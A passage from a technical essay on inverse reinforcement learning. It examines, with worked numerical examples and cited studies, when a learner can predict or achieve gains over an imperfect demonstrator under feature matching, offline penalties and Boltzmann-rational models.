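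Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds such mixtures without listing every policy. It starts with equal feature weights and computes the best policy for them. It compares that policy's feature counts with the demonstrator's and shifts weight towards the features on which the policy did relatively badly. After many such rounds, it returns an equal mixture of all the computed policies. With enough demonstrations and rounds, the mixture's true return is at least the demonstrator's plus $v^*$, minus a small error. Unlike the guarantee for feature matching, this one sets no upper limit on the return. The number of rounds needed grows with $\ln k$, while the bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm grows with $k \ln k$.

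### What the signs contribute

A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire point out that doing this for every feature forces the value of the game to zero, and their algorithm goes back to imitating the demonstrator. In the example, if the signs are no longer known, the opponent can put half the weight on the first feature and half on its negative. The two cancel, so every policy scores zero and the demonstrator is optimal again, even though the data haven't changed.

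The method can run without a demonstrator, by finding the policy with the highest worst-case return. In the example, it again finds the mixture at (0.65, 0.65), because the demonstrator scores 0.5 under any allowed weights and subtracting that score doesn't change which policy is best.

Syed and Schapire tested both versions in a simple simulator of a three-lane highway. The features rewarded speed and penalized collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and didn't care about collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and go off the road.

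| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both experts, including the one who was trying to crash. The game method improved on both, but it crashed more often after watching the fast expert than it did with no expert. The true reward might depend only on speed, in which case slowing down to avoid collisions would make the learner worse than the expert. The guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so watching a reckless one can make the learner more reckless.

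The guarantee holds only if the assumed signs of the weights are correct. Suppose the second feature in the numerical example is harmful, with true weights of 0.2 and −0.8. Switching from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.6) then changes the return by 0.04 − 0.08, a loss of 0.04. The sign is easy to determine for collisions, but higher speed isn't always better, and neither is a longer following distance.

A feature the learner doesn't measure can also erase the gain. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a benefit of 0.01 per step that only the demonstrator collects adds up to 0.1, the entire guaranteed gain from switching to (0.7, 0.6). The learner could not detect this, because a demonstrator who is optimal for a reward with three features can look suboptimal to a learner that measures only two.

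The feature counts also have to be accurate. For two features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and 95% confidence, Syed and Schapire's bound requires about 790,000 recorded runs to reduce the error to 0.1, even with no other source of error. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer runs are usually enough. But the counts can be as large as 10, so a difference of 0.1 can easily arise by chance.

### Beating each demonstration

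The game method beats the demonstrator's average. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) aim higher, trying to beat the individual demonstrations on every feature. They start from Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which holds that people facing hard decisions settle for an acceptable result instead of the best one. For example, a beginner who lands a simulated spacecraft without crashing may be content with a slow, jerky landing.

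They assume that the demonstrator judges a run by its costs, such as tilt or fuel, and that no cost has a negative weight. A run that is at least as cheap on every feature is then acceptable to any demonstrator who accepted the original. Economists call this Pareto dominance. The training objective, called subdominance, measures how far a run $\xi$ is from beating a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ by a margin on each feature:

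$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \alpha_k\,[f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)] + 1\big)$$

Here $f_k$ is the cost on feature $k$, and a larger $\alpha_k$ means a smaller margin. Suppose a demonstration has a tilt of 4 and fuel use of 6, and the learner's run has a tilt of 3 and fuel use of 6.5. With both $\alpha_k$ equal to 1, tilt contributes 0 and fuel contributes 1.5. The learner's total cost is lower, 9.5 against 10, but a demonstrator who cares mostly about fuel would prefer the demonstration, so the method keeps training the learner to use less fuel. Demonstrations that the learner already beats by the margin contribute nothing, so poor ones stop affecting the training.

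A learner can't always beat every demonstration. If one demonstration has costs of (1, 3) and another has (3, 1), a run needs (1, 1) or better to be at least as good as each of them on both costs, while (2, 2) is enough to match their average. The guarantee applies only where the subdominance reaches zero, and training may not reduce it that far.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from a deliberately undertrained program. Their main version, which practises in the simulator, beat the average true return of held-out demonstrations on all five. It scored 1,470 on Hopper, where the demonstrations averaged 858, and 1,688 on Walker, a two-legged robot, where they averaged 891. A version that learned only from the recordings scored 570 on Hopper, below the demonstrations' average.

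Non-expert people also landed the simulated spacecraft using a game controller, and scored 173 on average. The main version scored 193, a lead of 20 points, which is small given that the human scores had a standard deviation of 118. The other four versions scored between 6 and −487.

The designers' choice of features explains part of the success. For the walking robots, the costs included the inverse of forward speed, so going faster always counted as better, and forward speed also makes up much of the hidden true return in these tasks. When the features don't track the true return, beating the demonstrations on the features may not raise it. On Hopper, a rival imitation method called GAIL, which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish it from the demonstrator, beat demonstrations on every feature 6.4 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did. Its average true return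 was 601, well below the demonstrators' 858.

### Actions that the log doesn't contain

A learner working from a fixed log can predict a gain over the demonstrator even if it can choose any reward. The proof that the predicted gain is zero compares the demonstrator with every available policy, which requires checking every action in every state, but a log contains only some of these actions.

Kim and colleagues describe how this happens in their own offline algorithm. It fits a reward $r$ together with a value $v(s)$, which should be at least as high as the best return available from state $s$. For that to be true, every action has to satisfy

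$$v(s) \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

In small problems, the learner can impose this constraint on all actions. In large ones, the algorithm penalizes violations only on state-action pairs that appear in the log. Kim and colleagues call this a "support-limited relaxation" of the full constraint.

Suppose a commuter always takes route A and has never tried route E. Each day is a separate decision, so $v$ only has to be at least as high as the reward of every route. The learner fits a reward of 0.6 for A, and its neural network happens to output 0.9 for E. The learner checks $v$ only against the log, which contains only A, so $v = 0.6$ passes. The commuter's return is also 0.6, so the commuter looks optimal. When the learner optimizes the reward, it picks E and predicts a gain of 0.3.

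If the learner had checked E as well, $v$ would have had to be at least 0.9. The commuter would have fallen short by 0.3, so the learner would have rejected the reward. The predicted gain equals the violation that the learner didn't check. A reward of 0.1 for E would have fitted the log equally well.

In the previous section, the tunnel was better under every reward of the assumed form that fit the driver's choices. Here, though, the log puts no limit on the reward for E.

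Neural networks do produce such values. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that nothing constrains a learned value function beyond the range of the recorded actions. If the function rises along even one dimension of the action, such as the force on one joint of a robot, the learner may choose an extreme action that nobody intended. The log in offline reinforcement learning includes true rewards, but in IRL the learner has to infer those too, so it has even less information to correct such errors. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting problem reward extrapolation error.

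Optimization makes these errors worse by favoring the largest overestimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking the maximum over value estimates selects the most optimistic error, which later updates spread to other states. The same selection can happen with fitted rewards. Suppose 20 untried actions are all truly worth 0.5, and their fitted rewards are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 will be about 0.69 on average. If the demonstrator's usual action is worth 0.6 and the learner has fitted it correctly, the learner will switch, expecting to gain about 0.09, but will lose 0.1.

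In longer problems, a small error can do much more damage. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, filled in here with illustrative numbers. An agent waits in the first state for 50 steps on average, passes through a second state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal worth 20 before starting again. A full cycle takes 52 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.37 per step. If the fitted reward gives the second state +1 instead of −1, staying there forever appears to earn 1 point per step, while completing the cycle appears to earn only about 0.40. A learner that optimizes this reward will stay in the second state and actually earn −1 per step, the worst possible result.

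Van Roy's example is about wrong rewards in general, but it applies well to a fixed log. If the demonstrator always moves on from the second state, the log has no record of staying there, so a check limited to the log would accept the wrong reward.

Kim and colleagues suggest adding a penalty that makes pairs missing from the log look worse than the best available action. This removes the false gain from E, on the assumption that people leave out actions because they are bad. If E is a good road that the commuter never heard about, the penalty will make the learner avoid it.

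### Staying close to the demonstrator

The usual protection in offline reinforcement learning is to discourage the policy from leaving the recorded behaviour. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One penalizes the policy itself, and the other trains the value estimates to be low for actions with little support in the data.

The first form has a simple solution when each decision stands alone. Let $R(a)$ be the fitted reward for action $a$, and let $\lambda$ set the strength of the penalty. The learner maximizes

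$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_D(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the learner copies the demonstrator and grows as the two policies separate. Now define

$$\pi_\lambda(a) = \frac{\pi_D(a)\, e^{R(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_D(a)\, e^{R(a)/\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(a) = \lambda \log Z + \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\lambda(a)}{\pi_D(a)}$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

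$$\lambda \log Z \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\lambda(a)}$$

The remaining sum is also a divergence, so it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$. The best penalized policy is therefore $\pi(a) \propto \pi_D(a)\, e^{R(a)/\lambda}$. It shifts the demonstrator's probabilities toward actions with a high fitted reward, and the shift is larger when $\lambda$ is smaller.

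If the demonstrator is optimal under the fitted reward, the penalized policy is the demonstrator's own for any value of $\lambda$, because no other policy scores higher on the reward and every other policy incurs a penalty. For the driver who took routes A, B and C on 60, 30 and 10 days, the optimality assumption implies that the three routes have equal reward. The factor $e^{R(a)/\lambda}$ is the same for all of them, so the learner chooses the routes in the same 60, 30 and 10 proportions as the driver.

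If the fitted reward does prefer some actions, the penalty shrinks both the possible gain and the possible loss. Suppose the learner believes that routes A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 2. Without a penalty, it takes route A every day, which gains 2 if the learner is right and loses 2 if the values of A and C are swapped. With $\lambda = 5$, it takes route A about 79% of the time, and the gain and loss both fall to 1.07. The penalty gives no information about which case is true.

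A more general bound limits gains and losses equally, as the one for feature matching does. If true rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and the divergence between the two policies is $D$, their true returns differ by at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{2D}$. With a divergence of 0.02, the learner can gain or lose at most $0.2\,R_{\max}$ on a decision.

The penalty is much more useful against untried actions. If the demonstrator never takes road E, then $\pi_D(E) = 0$, and the penalized policy never takes it either, however high its fitted reward. In practice, the learner has to estimate $\pi_D$ with a model, which might give E a probability of 1%. Suppose E's fitted reward is 1 point above the other routes, but its true value is 10 points below them because of a flood. An unpenalized learner takes E every day and loses 10 points each time. With $\lambda = 1$, the learner takes it on 2.7% of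 days and loses an average of 0.27 points a day. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it takes E on 60% of days and loses an average of 6 points a day.

Choosing $\lambda$ is harder in IRL than in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, because demonstrations by an optimal demonstrator don't fix the scale of the reward. Multiplying every fitted reward by 5 has the same effect on the penalized policy as cutting $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.2. In problems with many steps, the formula uses an action's long-run value in place of $R(a)$, and small departures from the demonstrator can add up as they do in behavioural cloning.

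There is better reason to expect gains from the same penalty in offline reinforcement learning, because the log records the true reward for each action. Those rewards are evidence that some recorded actions were better than others, and the penalty keeps the learner where that evidence applies. An offline IRL learner with an optimal-demonstrator reward uses the same penalty but lacks evidence that some of the demonstrator's actions were better than others.

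### What offline experiments measure

*SR-Reward* (2025) tests a way to reduce false rewards for unseen behaviour in offline IRL. It builds a reward from how often the demonstrator's policy visits each state and action, then uses offline reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximizes that reward. To limit overestimation, it also trains the reward to be low on negative samples, which are examples of behaviour absent from the demonstrations. This significantly reduced errors on unseen state-action pairs in its tests. Overestimation can still occur far from the demonstrator's behaviour, so the method suits offline settings better than ones where the learner can explore.

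This measures how well the method removes false rewards, not whether the policy beats the demonstrator. The reward can also predict a gain because it treats common actions as good ones, an assumption that the next section examines. For the driver with three routes, a reward based on how often each route is taken would be 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Always taking A scores 0.6, while the driver's own mix averages 0.46, so the predicted gain is 0.14.

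*BiCQL-ML* (2025) combines reward fitting with value estimates that are deliberately low for unseen actions. In its theory, no policy has a higher return than the expert under the learned reward, so if the theory held, the reward would predict no gain over the expert. In its experiments, a separate learner trains on the reward in a simulator, with no penalty for departing from the expert's behaviour. One measure is how long this learner takes to reach 90% of the expert's performance, which tests whether it can catch up.

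An earlier method by Yue and colleagues raises the reward on expert data and on selected lower-quality data, and lowers it on behaviour generated by a learned model of the environment. Their theorem limits how far the policy can fall below the expert, based on the model's errors and on how much the two policies differ in the states and actions they visit. If the model is perfect, the expert's visits are known exactly, and the two sets of visits differ by 5%, the policy can lose at most 0.1 per step on a reward scale from −1 to 1. The same calculation limits any gain over the expert to 0.1. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the learner to stay near the expert, but not to do better.

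An experiment has to separate the fitted reward from the penalty to show whether the reward contributes anything. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this separation for offline learning with modified rewards. It also warns that cautious value estimates don't make a learned reward safe, and it recommends reporting performance on the original task. One simple test would be to replace the fitted reward with a constant and keep everything else the same. If the policy does equally well, the fitted reward wasn't responsible for the result.

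The test matters because copying alone can beat the average demonstration. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, behavioural cloning scored 1,283, while the held-out demonstrations averaged 686. A strongly penalized policy would stay close to such a copy and could score about as well even if its fitted reward were worthless.

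## Treating the demonstrator's lapses as random noise

A fitted reward can predict a gain over the demonstrator, even without errors in the fit, if the behavioural model allows for mistakes. The most popular model of this kind treats mistakes as random and makes each one less likely the more reward it loses. We can calculate how much room for improvement this leaves. But the calculation assumes that the demonstrator's common choices are better than the rare ones, and we can't confirm that from the log.

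### The Boltzmann model

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and carrying on from there. For a single decision, such as the choice of a route, it is just the reward of the action. In the Boltzmann model, the demonstrator chooses with probabilities

$$\pi_D(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly value influences choice. Its inverse, $\alpha = 1/\beta$, is the temperature. If one of two routes is better by 1 point, the driver takes it 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% of the time when $\beta = 5$. At $\beta = 0$ the driver picks at random.

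This is the entropy-regularized demonstrator from earlier, who maximizes return plus a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is $\alpha$ times the entropy, which for one decision is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a)$$

Entropy is zero for a driver who always takes the same route and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for one who takes each of three routes equally often. Over many steps, $H(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of the entropies at each step, and $Q$ includes future entropy bonuses. The previous section's derivation for the Kullback–Leibler penalty covers the one-decision case, because the divergence from a uniform policy over $n$ actions is $\ln n - H(\pi)$.

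*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the Boltzmann formula from axioms. One requires the ratio between the probabilities of two actions to depend only on the difference in their values, and another requires better actions to be more likely. With at least three actions, the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C, so the function that turns value differences into ratios must turn sums into products, which only an exponential does. A further axiom, which ties an action's probability to the value lost by removing it, produces the entropy bonus. Pitis offers these axioms as rules for how an artificial agent should choose, so they aren't evidence that people choose this way.

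Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar model from the other end. They wanted a probability for every path through a road network. Many distributions over paths match the demonstrator's feature counts, and they chose the most random of these, on the grounds that any other would express a preference that the data don't support. When each action has a certain outcome, the answer gives a path $\zeta$ with feature totals $f_\zeta$ the probability

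$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)}$$

where $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The learner then looks for the weights $w$ that make the recorded paths most probable. As Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, put it, maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to modelling humans as Boltzmann rational.

### How much room the model leaves

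Suppose the demonstrator maximizes $J(\pi \mid \hat R) + \alpha H(\pi)$. Then for every available policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi_D \mid \hat R) + \alpha H(\pi_D) \;\ge\; J(\pi \mid \hat R) + \alpha H(\pi)$$

Rearranging this for the policy $\pi^+$ with the highest return under $\hat R$ gives a ceiling on the predicted gain:

$$J(\pi^+ \mid \hat R) - J(\pi_D \mid \hat R) \;\le\; \alpha\,\big[H(\pi_D) - H(\pi^+)\big] \;\le\; \alpha\, H(\pi_D)$$

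The last step holds because entropy over a finite set of actions is never negative. So the learner can expect to gain at most the reward the demonstrator gave up by acting unpredictably. As the demonstrator's behaviour becomes more predictable, this limit falls to zero, which is the result for an optimal demonstrator.

The worker who went to the office every day out of habit shows this limitation. Staying home would have gained 18 points. But because the worker never broke the habit, the choices have zero entropy, and a learner with the Boltzmann model can't distinguish the habit from a good decision. It therefore predicts no gain, just as it did under the optimality assumption.

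### The three routes with noise

Now take the driver with 60 mornings on route A, 30 on B and 10 on C, and set $\alpha = 1$. The logarithms of the frequencies are rewards that explain the log exactly:

$$\ln 0.6 = -0.511, \qquad \ln 0.3 = -1.204, \qquad \ln 0.1 = -2.303$$

Raising $e$ to these powers gives back 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves more generally that the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy is always one of the rewards that fit. For the driver, every other reward that fits adds the same constant to all three routes, which doesn't change how the routes compare.

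The driver's own mix averages $0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 = -0.898$, and always taking A earns $-0.511$. The predicted gain is

$$\ln 0.6 + 0.898 = 0.387$$

Under the optimality assumption the same log implied that the three routes were equally good and the predicted gain was zero.

The driver's entropy is also 0.898, so the ceiling is more than twice the predicted gain. In a one-off decision, the exact formula for the gain is $\alpha\,[H(\pi_D) + \ln p_{\max}]$, where $p_{\max}$ is the frequency of the most common action. A driver who took the routes equally often would have the highest possible entropy, 1.099, but a predicted gain of zero, because no route would be more common than the others. A driver who took A on 98 mornings and each of the others once would have a predicted gain of only 0.092. The predicted gain is largest for a driver who has a clear favourite but often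 takes other routes.

### The size of the gain depends on an assumed temperature

The Boltzmann formula contains $\beta$ and the reward only as a product. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can separate $\beta$ from the scale of the reward. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this problem in competitive games, where a very rational player with little at stake behaves like a very irrational one with a lot at stake.

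For the driver, the predicted gain is $0.387\,\alpha$, which is 0.039 if $\alpha = 0.1$ and 3.87 if $\alpha = 10$. The learner picks route A in both cases, so the temperature doesn't affect the choice between these routes. It matters when the learner compares the gain with something outside the log. If replacing the driver reduces the reward by 1 point a day, the switch is a net gain at $\alpha = 10$ and a net loss at $\alpha = 1$.

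A known difference in reward between two options could fix the scale. Suppose two routes differ only in a toll of 1 point. If the driver takes the free route 73% of the time, the temperature $\alpha$ is about 1, and if 60% of the time, it is about 2.5. But this requires outside knowledge of how much the driver minds a toll. Most methods assume a value for $\alpha$ instead. For example, the main guarantees of Villin and colleagues, who let the learner choose where to watch the expert, take the expert's temperature as known.

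### Three drivers with the same log

To check whether the gain is real, suppose that the best route is truly worth 1 and the other two 0. The learner sees the same 100 mornings whichever route is best, so it always takes A and predicts a gain of 0.387.

| Truly best route | Driver's average | Always taking A | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

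The Boltzmann model rules out the last two rows. Under that model, the best of three options is chosen at least a third of the time on average, and no other option is chosen more often. A driver whose best route was B would therefore never settle into taking A twice as often. This conclusion rests on the model, because the log doesn't record what the routes were worth. A real driver could easily keep taking A because B used to have roadworks. The next section covers regular errors like this one, which don't average out.

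### Whether the demonstrator wants to be unpredictable

Even if A is the best route, the gain depends on how we interpret the entropy bonus. The calculation so far treats the bonus as a description of error, meaning that the driver wanted A every day and sometimes slipped. The formula fits equally well if the driver likes variety, or likes being able to decide each morning.

In that case the bonus is part of what the driver wants, so it belongs in the score. With $\alpha = 1$, the driver's mix scores $-0.898 + 0.898 = 0$, while always taking A gets no bonus and scores $-0.511$. Switching to always taking A is now predicted to lose 0.511 instead of gaining 0.387, although the log and the fitted rewards are the same.

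Pitis calls the bonus an option premium, meaning the extra value of choosing for yourself over having the same outcome imposed on you. In that account, whether to include it is a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose. A commuter may or may not value that ability. Presumably nobody wants variation in a surgeon's or pilot's actions for its own sake, so removing it is an improvement if the common action is the right one.

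### Small changes in the model can change the best action

The Boltzmann model's conclusions depend on how the designer lists the options. Suppose route A has three nearly identical variants that use different lanes at a roundabout, and the driver takes each of them on 20 mornings. The most frequent single action is now B, with 30, although the driver has not changed. The learner fits $\ln 0.3$ to B and $\ln 0.2$ to each variant of A, always takes B, and predicts a gain of 0.353. Pitis warns that the axiom behind the model fails for similar or correlated actions, and here that failure changes which route the learner treats as an improvement.

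In longer problems, the model can apply to whole paths or to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two on a small road map with three equally good paths to the destination. One road from the start leads straight there, and the other later forks into two paths. Their model applies to whole paths and gives each a probability of one third. The action-based model, used in earlier Bayesian IRL work, scores each turn by its best continuation, so it splits the first choice 50/50 and gives the paths 50%, 25% and 25%. They object that the policy with the highest reward may not be the most probable one under the action-based model.

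The path model and the action-based model are both standard ways to formalize "noisily optimal", but they can infer different rewards from the same behavior and so disagree about how much the driver could improve. If a driver takes the direct path half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the path model with $\alpha = 1$ infers that the direct path is better by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and predicts a gain of 0.35 from always using it. The action-based model infers that the three paths tie and predicts no gain. If the driver takes each path a third of the time, the path model predicts no gain, while the action-based model predicts a gain of 0.23 from always heading for the fork.

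Hong and colleagues studied how much such errors in the behavioural model affect the inferred reward. They first show how to construct, for any problem with continuous actions and any set of recordings, a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model yet wants something very different from what the learner infers. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings, so they consider it unlikely in practice.

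Their second result assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this rules out people who start to prefer vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real demonstrator and the assumed one. They found that many natural biases met the condition in grid mazes and in a lunar-landing game, where the data included recordings of real people. They also give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

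A bound like this could support a claimed gain if we had separate evidence of how close the model is to the driver. The actual gain from always taking A is $0.4v_A - 0.3v_B - 0.1v_C$, so if each fitted value is within $e$ of the truth, the gain is within $0.8e$ of 0.387 and stays positive as long as $e$ is below 0.48. But to measure how close the model is, we would need to know what the driver would do under a known reward, and the log doesn't contain that.

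### Matching the demonstrator or optimizing the reward

Brown and colleagues wrote that maximum-entropy methods are robust to occasional mistakes, but that the methods' performance is "explicitly tied to the performance of the demonstrator". The predicted gain of 0.387 is for a different policy, so it does not contradict their statement.

Fitting the model produces a reward and also a random policy, the one the demonstrator follows according to the model. Ziebart and colleagues show that at the best-fitting weights, this policy has the same feature counts as the demonstrator and therefore the same true return, so Brown and colleagues are right about this policy. In the route example, the fitted policy takes A, B and C on 60%, 30% and 10% of mornings, as the demonstrator does, so its actual gain over the demonstrator is zero whatever the routes are worth.

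Maximizing the fitted reward without the entropy bonus gives a different policy, which always takes A. Its feature counts differ from the driver's, and it can be better or worse than the driver. Keeping a smaller bonus gives a policy in between. If the learner fits the reward with $\alpha = 1$ and then optimizes it with a temperature of 0.5, it takes the routes 78%, 20% and 2% of the time. We can therefore learn little about this question from a published result for a maximum-entropy method until we know which of these policies the researchers ran.

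Ziebart and colleagues used their model to predict behaviour. They fitted it to GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, and tested it on trips they had held back. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. This is a good result for prediction, but the test would have counted a better route than the driver's as an error.

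Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, tested the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward, expressed here as a cost. Their demonstrations were five flawed attempts to hover a simulated helicopter, made by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. The fitted random policy matches the demonstrations' expected true cost by design, but the optimal controller for the fitted cost had a lower true cost than the demonstrations. They state that in this setting, the controller optimized for the fitted cost is always at least as good as the demonstrator, and often better.

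That guarantee is much stronger than any available for the driver, because the simulated helicopter responds linearly and the cost is quadratic, meaning it grows with the square of the distance from the target. The fitted random policy is then the optimal controller for the fitted cost plus jitter that averages zero. Jitter in either direction raises the cost, so removing it can only help. A driver choosing between routes has no such structure, and dropping B and C may remove the best route.

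The result also depends on whether the designer specifies the target. Suppose a pilot's position averages 2 metres to the right of the hover point, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The average squared error is $4 + 1 = 5$. If the learner has to infer the target, it places the target 2 metres to the right, and removing the jitter reduces the error only to 4. If the designer fixes the target at the hover point, the learner treats the whole deviation as noise, and the optimal controller reduces the error to 0. So 4 of the 5 units of improvement come from the designer specifying the target.

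### Copying the most common action

A learner can get the same improvement on the three routes without a reward by copying the driver's frequencies and then always taking the most common route. In a one-off decision with a separate reward for each action, the fitted reward is the logarithm of the frequency, so the most frequent action always has the highest reward. The reward can help in longer problems, where optimizing it means planning ahead, and in environments where the driver was not observed.

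*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this trick succeeds. It proves that an exact copy of a group of experts is never better than the best of them, because its score is the group's average. Low-temperature sampling can change this by exaggerating the copy's preference for its most likely choices. If an expert chooses perfectly most of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the options, a copy sampled at a low enough temperature beats the expert. Suppose our driver took the best route on 80% of mornings and picked at random among all three on the other 20%. The log would show the best route on about 87% of mornings and each of the others on about 7%, and always taking the most common route would be perfect.

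They also tested this on human play, training language-model-style networks on chess games from the website Lichess by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character of the game record and received no reward. When sampled at a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them.

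This is evidence that the mistakes of many weak players are random enough to cancel out, at least partly. The players are numerous and varied, and they often make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that the improvement comes from doing much better in a fairly small share of positions, and that it needs diverse data. A log from a single demonstrator has less to average over, and averaging would not remove a mistake that all the players share.

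### Teachers who want nearly the same thing

Randomness can also enter through what people want. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) consider many teachers, each of whom acts optimally for a personal reward made up of a shared reward plus random noise on the feature weights. The aim is to do well on the shared reward. Most teachers are suboptimal for that reward, so there is room to improve on them even though each is optimal for their own.

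Matching the teachers' combined feature counts does about as well as the average teacher, for the reason already given. Noothigattu and colleagues then prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do better, even with unlimited data. The proof uses one decision with three actions. The first action is moderately good on two features, and each of the other two is very good on one feature and slightly bad on the other. The shared reward weights the features equally, which makes the first action best. But many teachers favor one feature over the other, and the feature values can be set so that exactly a third of the teachers choose each action.

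Adding features makes it possible to build a second shared reward under which a different action is best and the teachers still split into thirds. A learner that sees three equal groups can't tell which reward the teachers share. Every policy takes at least one of the three actions no more than a third of the time. If any of the three could be the best, that one could be, and then the learner would do no better than the average teacher.

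In less extreme cases, the learner can do better. For a single decision with independent Gaussian noise on the weights, it can search for shared weights that would produce the observed proportions of choices. It can then check whether any other weights would produce the same proportions but make a different action best. If so, the log doesn't determine which action is best.

One of their test problems has a balanced action with features (1, 1) and two lopsided ones with (2, −δ) and (−δ, 2). The shared weights are (1, 1), so with δ = 0.5 the balanced action is worth 2 and the others 1.5. A teacher whose personal weights are 1.5 and 0.5 scores the three at 2, 2.75 and 0.25 and picks the first lopsided action. With 500 teachers and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the balanced action was the most common choice only when δ was above about 1. Below that, the most common action was usually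 wrong, but their method still found the right one in every run until δ was close to zero.

Here the inferred reward does better than copying, but a Boltzmann model with a separate reward for each action would have failed. If 20% of the teachers chose the balanced action and 40% chose each of the others, that model would assign the highest reward to a lopsided action and predict a gain. The learner would then earn 1.5 by the shared reward, less than the average teacher's 1.6. The method of Noothigattu and colleagues avoids this because it uses the known features of each action and assumes that the noise is in the teachers' weights. From the same 500 choices, it recommends the balanced action, which beats the average teacher.

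## Demonstrators who err systematically

Random lapses show up in the log because the demonstrator sometimes does the better thing, but a systematic error may not. For example, the worker who went to the office every day out of habit would leave the same log as one who loves the office. To predict a gain for the first worker and not the second, the learner needs an account of which behaviour was a mistake, and the log doesn't contain one.

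### Every predicted gain is a sum of alleged mistakes

For a single decision, let $m$ be the highest inferred reward of any action. The predicted gain is

$$\sum_a \pi_D(a)\,\big[\,m - \hat R(a)\,\big]$$

The predicted gain is a sum over actions, and each term is how often the demonstrator takes an action times the reward lost by not taking the best one. Under the Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1, the predicted gain is 0.387 for the driver who took routes A, B and C on 60, 30 and 10 mornings. The 30 mornings on B contribute 0.208, because the model treats each as a mistake that loses 0.693 in reward. The 10 mornings on C contribute 0.179, because each loses 1.792.

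In longer problems, the same sum is taken over the steps of the demonstrator's own path. At each step, the learner subtracts the value of the demonstrator's action from the value of the best action and discounts the difference. Both values assume optimal behaviour from then on. An action therefore adds to the predicted gain only if it is a mistake under the inferred reward, so a reason to expect the gain must include a reason to consider those actions mistakes.

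### Three drivers behind one log

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward and a planner. The planner is any rule that turns a reward into a policy, so it represents all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy.

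Their theorem concerns deterministic policies, but the same construction works for the driver with three routes:

| Planner | Reward for A, B, C | Recommended route | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy maximizer | −0.51, −1.20, −2.30 | A | 0.387 |
| Noisy minimizer | 0.51, 1.20, 2.30 | C | 1.405 |
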